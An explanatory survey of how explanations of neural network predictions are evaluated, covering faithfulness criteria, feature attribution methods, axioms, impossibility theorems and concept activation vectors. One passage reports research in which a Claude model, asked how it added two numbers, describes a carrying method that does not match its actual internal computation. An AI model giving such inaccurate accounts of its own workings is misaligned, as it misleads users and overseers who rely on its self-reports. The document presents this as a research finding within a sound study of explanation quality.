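# Evaluating the quality of explanations of deep neural network predictions

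## What an explanation of a prediction is and what can be good about it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. An answer might be the name of the object in a photograph, the chance that a borrower defaults, or the next word of a text. The finished network returns an answer without a reason. Engineers can read every parameter, but this tells them little. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single image.

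Deep neural networks give predictions without reasons, and the field of explainable AI tries to supply them. In this field, an explanation is a statement, a score map or a set of concepts that a person or a program offers as the reason why a network gave a particular output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines the word more widely, as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. Explanations can be wrong, incomplete or useless, so they need to be evaluated just as predictions do.

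### From input to probability

The input to a network is a list of numbers. For an image they give the brightness of each pixel in each colour, for a table the value in each column, and for a text a code for each word or piece of a word. Each pixel, column or word is an input feature. A typical layer of the network forms many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. For the first layer,

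h = σ(Wx + b),

where x is the input, W and b contain the layer's parameters, σ is the non-linear function and h is the resulting list of numbers. The next layer takes h as its input, and so on. Researchers call the values inside the network hidden activations, and a single position in a layer a unit or neuron. Without the non-linear step, all the layers together would amount to one weighted sum of the input features, and anyone could read off the weight of each. Even that would not always settle the matter: Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that when features correlate with one another, the weights no longer give adequate information about what each contributes.

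The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Suppose the logits for "zebra", "horse" and "dog" are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a change to the image lowers only the horse logit, to 0, the probability of "zebra" rises to 0.79 while its logit stays at 2. Correct explanations of the zebra logit and the zebra probability can therefore differ for the same image.

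Many explanation methods rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes with each input feature. If the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to one pixel is 4, then raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.04. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a larger change may have a quite different effect. Explanation methods use gradients with respect to the input or the hidden activations, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the parameters.

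### Where explanations come from and how much they cover

Post-hoc methods explain a network after training, without changing it. A feature attribution, for example, scores each input feature's contribution to the output. Other explanations are built into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have named, such as "striped", and then computes its output from them, so every output comes with a list of the predicted properties.

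Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can understand by design, because their explanations are faithful to what they compute. Rudin disputes the usual objection that this restriction reduces accuracy, saying that for tables with meaningful columns there is often no significant difference. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin grants that image recognition is harder, but says some interpretability is possible there too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text as a language model processes them. Researchers treated these weights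 as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation is about one prediction ("these pixels raised the zebra score in this photograph"), while a global one is about a whole class or the whole model ("stripes raise the zebra score"). A global explanation can be true on average but false for a particular photograph. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, most methods explained single predictions, and feature importance scores were the most common form of explanation.

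### Faithfulness, plausibility, comprehensibility, stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use it. Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations, and that running a method twice on the same input gives the same explanation.

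An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how one of Anthropic's Claude models adds 36 and 59. Two computations run in parallel, one estimating the sum roughly and the other determining its last digit, and together they produce 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation is clear and plausible, but it does not match the computation that the researchers found. Their tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may contain artefacts of the tools.

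Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can always explain a network completely by revealing every parameter and mathematical operation. Such an explanation is faithful, but nobody could read it. For ResNet, it would list ten billion steps per image. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This holds for an explanation meant to replace the model. It is less clear for one that describes only part of the computation, since a partial account can be true of the part it describes. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth").

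Rudin gives an example of each kind of failure. Heat maps for one photograph of a dog looked essentially the same whether they showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly mark the relevant pixels and still leave out what the network does with them. In the second example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a simpler model that does use race can reproduce the predictions fairly well. The explanation "arrest predicted because the person is black" would then fit the outputs but misdescribe the computation, so agreement with a model's outputs is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS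 is proprietary, however, and Rudin says only that it may not depend on race beyond these correlations.

A poor explanation can easily score well on a single criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods for explainable AI, gives the example of an explanation that names the same concept for every input. Such an explanation is short and perfectly stable, but almost certainly unfaithful. Similarly, a heat map that marks the entire image omits nothing relevant but is useless.

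### How surveys have sorted the criteria

Researchers have proposed far more criteria than these four. Nauta and colleagues condensed them into twelve properties, grouped by whether they concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its relation to the user. Faithfulness falls under content, brevity under presentation and plausibility under relation to the user. They also reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. One in three contained only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five included a test with users.

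Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that each introduced a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and merged the measures into 41 groups. They classify the groups by the quality measured, the type of explanation the measure applies to, and how deeply the measurement interferes with the model. They list seven qualities, two related to human understanding and five technical. The scale of interference runs from measures that need only the explanation and the input, through those that alter the input or the model, to those that need data or models built for the purpose. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, has the most measures, with 18 of the 41 groups addressing it directly. They treat it as the foundation of the other qualities, because an explanation that need not be faithful could be arbitrary.

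Evaluations also differ in who judges the explanation. The survey *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* distinguishes experiments with the intended users on a real task, experiments with lay people on a simplified task, and calculations that involve no people.

Researchers have not settled on names for the criteria. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) compared fifteen surveys and found the same criteria under different names. Different criteria also share a name. In the meta survey's table, "consistency" means that different inputs should not have identical explanations, whereas Nauta and colleagues use the word to mean that identical inputs should have identical explanations. Löfström and colleagues also found no threshold for an acceptable score in any of the surveys. An evaluator can therefore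 report that one method scores better than another, but has no agreed way to tell whether either is good enough.

### Why faithfulness is hard to check

Checking an explanation against the model requires knowing how the model reached its output, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct explanations in advance and grade a method against them, as is done for classifiers with labelled photographs.

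Inspecting a heat map by eye cannot show whether it marks what the network actually used. Suppose a network correctly recognises a cow, but the heat map marks the grass and not the animal. The map may be accurate and reveal a flaw in the network, which relies on grass, or the network may rely on the cow and the map may be wrong. A map that marks the cow looks right but may also be wrong, since the network may have used the grass.

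An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

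Tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. They derive something that ought to be true of a faithful explanation and check whether it is. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, and did not endorse them all:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then at fault.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that change sharply between such inputs are then suspect.
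- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

Each of these assumptions can fail. In the phrase "not good", the effect of one word depends on the other, so their contributions are not independent. The surveys disagree about the assumption on equal predictions. Nauta and colleagues include a version of it among their properties, while Dembinsky and colleagues reject it because models with the same predictions can have radically different internals. They disagree partly about whether an explanation should be faithful to the relation between inputs and outputs or to the computation that produces it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a single counterexample can refute a method, but tests based on these assumptions can hardly ever confirm that a method is faithful. They propose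 measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) optimised language models for one measure of the faithfulness of their written reasoning and found that other faithfulness measures did not consistently improve. This suggests that measures of "faithfulness" do not all capture the same property.

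### When someone wants a misleading explanation

Not everyone involved in an explanation wants it to be good. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer looking for faults in a model with a bank that must tell an applicant why it refused a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision as discriminatory, so the bank has an incentive to give one that leaves nothing to contest. The bank may not need to tamper with anything, because post-hoc methods leave it enough choice to pick an explanation that suits it. An adversary who does tamper can alter the input, the model or the explanation data, which are the examples a method builds its explanation from, such as the photographs that define "striped". *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023),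 a survey of such attacks, warns that they can mislead audits, debugging and scientific discovery. How serious an attack is depends on its threat model, a statement of what the adversary knows, can change and wants. The bank controls its own model and usually the explanation data too. A loan applicant controls at most the input, and a stranger who uploads pictures to a public image collection may influence only the explanation data.

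## How feature attribution methods assign credit

Feature attribution methods differ in what they count as a feature's contribution to the output. A model with three inputs is enough to see this. Each input is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the score is

s = 0.8(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + 0.2·x3.

The bracket equals 1 if x1, x2 or both are present, and 0 if neither is. The first two features are redundant because either one adds the full 0.8, and adding the other doesn't change the score. For example, a zebra detector might respond to stripes on the flank (x1) or on the neck (x2), and add a little for a mane (x3). The score is 1 when every feature is present, at x = (1,1,1), and 0 at the baseline (0,0,0), the reference input that stands for "feature absent". The formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, which some methods require.

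### Changing one feature at a time

If a class score (logit) were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. In a deep network, the gradient of the score takes the place of these weights, but only for small changes to the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this gradient to make heat maps called saliency maps. For a given image and class, the method computes the gradient of the score with respect to each colour channel of each pixel, then keeps the largest absolute value for each pixel. This requires a single backward pass.

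In the toy model, the gradient is 0.8(1 − x2) with respect to x1, 0.8(1 − x1) with respect to x2, and 0.2 with respect to x3. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the gradient attribution is therefore (0, 0, 0.2).

Occlusion removes a feature outright and needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. In one photograph, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier predicted "tennis ball" because the ball was still visible. Occlusion requires one run of the network for each position of the square. In the toy model, removing x1 or x2 alone leaves the score at 1, and removing x3 alone lowers it to 0.8, so the attributions are again (0, 0, 0.2).

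### Adding up changes on the way from the baseline

A gradient of zero does not mean that a feature had no effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the feature. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

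IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For images, the baseline is usually black, so the points along the line are copies of the input image that grow steadily brighter.

On this line, the toy model's three inputs all equal α. The gradient with respect to x1 is 0.8(1 − α), which falls from 0.8 to 0 along the line and averages 0.4. The attribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

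A computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. With 20 points, their formula gives 0.38 instead of 0.4 for each of x1 and x2. The three numbers then add up to 0.96, and the user can measure the approximation error by comparing this total with the true change in score, which is 1.

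The other way of adding up changes comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Shapley values divide a joint profit among players. The features take the players' places. Put them in some order, switch them on one after another and credit each with the change it causes when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. As a formula,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

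where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the toy model x1 arrives before x2 in half of the orders and earns 0.8; in the other half it arrives after x2 and earns nothing. Its value is 0.4, and the full result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), as with Integrated Gradients.

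An exact calculation needs the output for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features, which is 8 for the toy model but over a million for 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced approximations that need less computation, under the name SHAP. One of them, Kernel SHAP, builds on an earlier method, LIME, and obtains the values by fitting a weighted sum to the outputs for many combinations of features.

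### Fitting a simpler model, or reading a hidden layer

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) approximates the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a weighted sum of a few patches, say ten, to the network's outputs, giving more influence to images that differ less from the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. For text, LIME uses words instead of patches.

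In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model built from 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered inputs, but about ten minutes to explain an image classification by the Inception network. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME cannot explain why a model labels a photograph "retro" if the reason is its sepia tone, because no patch is responsible. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well.

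The user must also decide how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose LIME uses all eight on/off combinations of the toy model's features and gives a combination with k features switched off the weight exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, the fit assigns 0.215 each to x1 and x2. With σ = 0.5, it assigns each about 0.01, almost the same as occlusion. A very large σ gives 0.4 each, but the fitted sum then predicts a score of 1.2 for the original input, whose actual score is 1. Lundberg and Lee object to choosing such settings by rules of thumb. Kernel SHAP sets the weights so that the fit must be exact for the complete and empty inputs, and the resulting attributions are the Shapley values.

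Grad-CAM works on a hidden layer of an image classifier. The later convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to one region of the picture, produce a set of small maps, each showing where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every position in these maps and average it over each map. This gives map A^k a weight α_k. The heat map is

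L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.3, a place where both have the value 2 scores 0.4, and a place where only the second is active scores zero. The ReLU step discards evidence against the class, which often belongs to other objects in the picture. Grad-CAM costs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. The toy model has no such layer, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

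Another family of methods changes the rules of the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution treat the ReLU steps differently from an ordinary gradient and produce sharp, detailed maps. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for the cat and the dog in a photograph of both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replace gradients with finite differences from a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

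### Why the answers for the toy model differ

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Cost for n features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | n + 1 runs |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley values, exact | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2ⁿ runs |
| LIME with σ = 1 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.2 | 0.63 | as many runs as the user chooses |

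All of these rows are correct. The gradient and occlusion measure how the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. When x2 is present, removing x1 doesn't change the score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the score's rise, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, among the features. Together, x1 and x2 account for 0.8 of that rise, and because they play the same role, each gets 0.4.

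Readers can draw wrong conclusions when they mistake one kind of answer for the other. From (0, 0, 0.2), a reader might conclude that the model ignores x1 and x2, yet removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.2. From (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), a reader might expect removing x1 to lower the score by 0.4, but the score doesn't change.

Attribution methods also give different explanations on real models. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

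### Axioms as a first standard of quality

Without a known correct answer, one way to judge a method is to require properties that any reasonable division of credit should have. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route because every experiment they could think of mixed up three sources of error: the altered images, the model and the attribution method. Four of the properties, or axioms, recur throughout the literature:

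- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature on which the model does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

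On the toy model, completeness is the only axiom that separates the two pairs of methods. The gradient and occlusion satisfy the other three axioms, but their attributions add up to 0.2 and leave 0.8 of the score unexplained. Completeness is desirable when the size of the output matters, such as when someone wants to break down an insurance premium by cause. It is also why x1 receives 0.4 even though removing it would not change the score.

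Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all four axioms in the list, but they do not always agree. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller number, which alone determines the output. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The two methods agree on the toy model because its only interaction is a product, which both divide equally. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a similar set of axioms, but later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four different sets of axioms,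 each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One set replaces symmetry with a stronger condition.

The choice of baseline is also open. Someone who takes "absent" to mean "average" might set the toy model's baseline to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients and Shapley values then both give (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the mane counts as much as the stripes on the flank. Every axiom still holds, because the axioms determine how to divide the difference from the baseline but not which baseline to choose. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that each choice assumes something different about what a missing feature is. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel zero credit, since x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the object is a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero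 and contains no signal, but they admit that an image of random noise can meet these criteria as well as a black image does.

SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with an average over data, and when features are correlated, the scores depend on how that average is taken. For example, a model might compute 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x3 and not use x2, with data in which x1 and x2 are always equal and are 1 half the time. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. Under this definition, x1 and x2 get 0.2 each for an input where both are 1, because knowing that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1. If the absent features instead take random values from the data regardless of the known ones, a simplification that Lundberg and Lee also use, x1 gets 0.4 and x2 gets 0. The second version describes the model's computation, while the first also reflects the correlation in the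 data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want authors to report the baseline and similar choices with every heat map. This would at least reveal the choices that Bordt and colleagues warned a bank could exploit to pick a convenient explanation.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

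Even with an agreed baseline, an attribution may not answer the reader's question. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider a person who uses attributions to decide between two hypotheses about a model. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau et al. rate a decision rule by its worst-case probability of being right under each hypothesis. Someone who ignores the model and answers "raise" 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under the other, for a total of 1. They prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP, can guarantee a higher total.

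The theorem also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the small neighbourhood of the input that the question is about, and that the class of possible models include functions that behave one way in that neighbourhood and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition.

A case with one feature shows why the result holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Between them, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, which is 1 for both models. If these trends continue past the input, a small increase in the feature raises A's score and lowers B's, but a reader cannot tell the models apart from the attribution alone. Linearity extends the argument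 to models that add up the effects of many features.

The plain gradient distinguishes A from B, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B. It looked like the weaker method when the standard was completeness, because it is not complete. Running the model again with a slightly higher income also distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise users to define the task first, and they show that repeated evaluations of the model can then do better than more elaborate attributions.

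The theorem is a worst-case result, establishing that misleading models exist within the class. It does not establish how often training produces one. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. Integrated Gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from the resulting attributions.

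Redundant features also make it difficult to rank features. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, training could produce either 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x3 or 0.8·x2 + 0.2·x3, which make the same predictions on every example. A faithful ranking puts x1 above x2 for the first model and below it for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry largely the same information. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that scores add up, since a ranking has no scores. The practical solution is to report x1 and x2 as tied.

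### Separating the baseline from the path

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, but other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. In the toy model, a path that raises x1 fully before raising x2 gives (0.8, 0, 0.2). Several recent methods use image generators to find curved paths. Their developers argue that the straight line passes through unnaturally dark images on which the network's gradients are unreliable, and they report large improvements over Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. But these methods usually also replace the black baseline with noise, so it was unclear which change had helped.

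Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the two. They write every path as a straight line between its endpoints plus a deviation that is zero at both ends:

γ(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ + ξ_t,

where x₀ is the baseline, x₁ the input and ξ_t the deviation. Because the endpoints fix the total, bending the path can only move credit from some features to others. Where features do not interact it cannot even do that, which is why x3 gets 0.2 on every path in the toy model. Changing the baseline, by contrast, changes the total itself. They also prove that for one popular class of generator, based on optimal transport, the ideal paths are straight anyway.

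Their experiments covered three image collections (ImageNet, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers) and two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer. With each of two generators, they removed one component at a time from the complete method and compared the results on nine measures. Each comparison consisted of 48 statistical tests per generator.

They first straightened the paths and kept the baselines. With a diffusion model as generator, straight paths did better in 33 tests and worse in 3. With the second generator, PixelDiT, they did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in 25. Curved paths therefore brought no consistent benefit, though the PixelDiT result does not favour straight ones either. Next they shuffled the baselines among the images, so that no image kept the one generated for it. Across both generators, this improved results in 33 of 96 tests and worsened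 them in 7. Finally they dropped the generator and used a straight line from a single image of Gaussian noise, clipped to the permitted pixel range. This did better than the diffusion version in 40 tests and worse in none, and better than the PixelDiT version in 23 and worse in 5.

Averaging the attributions from 16 such noise baselines worked best. This method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, ranked first of 15 methods on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. With the same amount of computation, it also beat an average over 16 different paths from one noise baseline in 40 of 48 tests. On the deletion measure, which is low when removing the top-ranked pixels quickly destroys the prediction, ordinary Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scored 0.264, a single noise baseline scored 0.127, and the average of 16 scored 0.090. Most of the gain came from replacing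 the black image with noise, which requires no extra computation, whereas averaging multiplies the number of gradient computations by 16.

The ranking excludes three older methods that ran on only one of the classifiers. One of these, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. It had higher averages on all three measures of whether the map falls on the object, but its maps changed little when Kavak and Wachinger asked for an explanation of a different class. They did not test methods that follow curved paths through the compressed image space of an autoencoder.

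Part of the averaged noise baselines' advantage on the measures that remove pixels may come from how those measures fill the gaps. They use the average colour of the training images, which is much closer to the average of the noise baselines than to black, so the method and the test represent missing pixels in similar ways. This cannot explain why the averaged noise baselines also did well on object location and class sensitivity, where no pixels are removed.

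## How concept-based explanations are produced

A heat map shows which parts of a picture contributed to the output, but not which of their properties mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker. The heat map marks the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The network may have responded to their colour, their shape or both, and the map doesn't show which. Such maps mark the head or upper body of almost every bird, whatever the species.

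Heat maps are even less helpful when the network makes a strange mistake. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe an image classifier that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A standard heat map did not explain the error, but their method traced it to two visual patterns. They interpreted these as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow.

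Readers of heat maps tend to guess at what the maps don't show. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on photographs with captions written into them, then tested the classifiers without captions to see whether they relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people tried to work out the same thing from heat maps. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

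Concept-based explanations explain a prediction by naming a property of the input, such as "striped". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Such a function is difficult to connect with what happens inside the network. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer, so that moving the activations along the "striped" direction has the same effect on later layers as adding stripes to the picture.

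### Testing a concept that the user has chosen

Kim and colleagues called their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user proceeds as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things, and random photographs for contrast. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the hidden activations h at one layer.
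3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. Its boundary consists of the points where v · h + b = 0. The vector v, scaled to length one, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped examples. It is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra logit z changes as the activations move along v.
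5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

In symbols, with X as the set of zebra photographs,

S(x) = ∇z(h(x)) · v,

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|.

If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The score is a global explanation. If the linear classifier cannot separate the two groups, the layer probably does not encode the concept. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people were easier to separate at later layers.

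Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. A meaningless vector may score 0.9 in one run, but a score of 0.1 is about as likely. In one layer of the GoogLeNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. The test guards against accidental vectors, but the striped photographs may still differ from the random ones in more than their stripes.

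TCAV needs few examples. Using 30 photographs per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested. They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This was consistent with a known error of the model, which often graded mild cases as moderate.

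### Cheaper ways to compute the vector

Hundreds of repetitions require a lot of computation in large networks. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 alone produces 100,352 activations per image. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier by subtracting the average activations over all examples, including random ones, from the average for the concept examples. This was on average 46 times faster than fitting a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier.

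Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, had proposed a similar calculation for a different reason. A classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups, which may not be the direction of the concept. If an unrelated property varies a lot, tilting the classifier's vector to cancel that variation can separate the groups better. Their PatternCAV is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. To test it, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the activations changed. PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector at every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, although the SVM separated the groups better.

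Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the two shortcuts are the same up to scale. Let m_C and m_N be the average activations of the concept and non-concept examples. If there are equally many of each, the overall average lies halfway between the two, and

FastCAV = m_C − (m_C + m_N)/2 = ½(m_C − m_N) = ½ PatternCAV.

If the numbers of concept and non-concept examples differ, the factor is the non-concept examples' share of the total instead of ½. The factor doesn't change the direction, so it doesn't affect the TCAV score, which depends only on the direction.

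Pahde and colleagues present the vector as more accurate than the SVM's, while Schmalwasser and colleagues present it as a substitute that leads to the same insights. Both claims can be right, but for different data. The proof that FastCAV matches an SVM assumes, among other things, that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. When the spread is uneven, the two vectors can differ.

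The toy model from the discussion of attribution methods can illustrate what the TCAV score measures. Suppose the model's three numbers are activations in a hidden layer, for stripes on the flank, stripes on the neck and a mane, and its formula computes the zebra score from them. The average activations are (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) for the striped examples and (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for the random ones. The third number differs because the striped set happens to contain more manes. PatternCAV is the difference between the averages, (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), or about (0.70, 0.70, 0.17) when scaled to length one. For a zebra with all three features, the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2) and S is 0.03. For a zebra whose neck is hidden, the gradient is (0, 0.8, 0.2) and S is 0.59. Both values of S are positive, so the TCAV score is 1.

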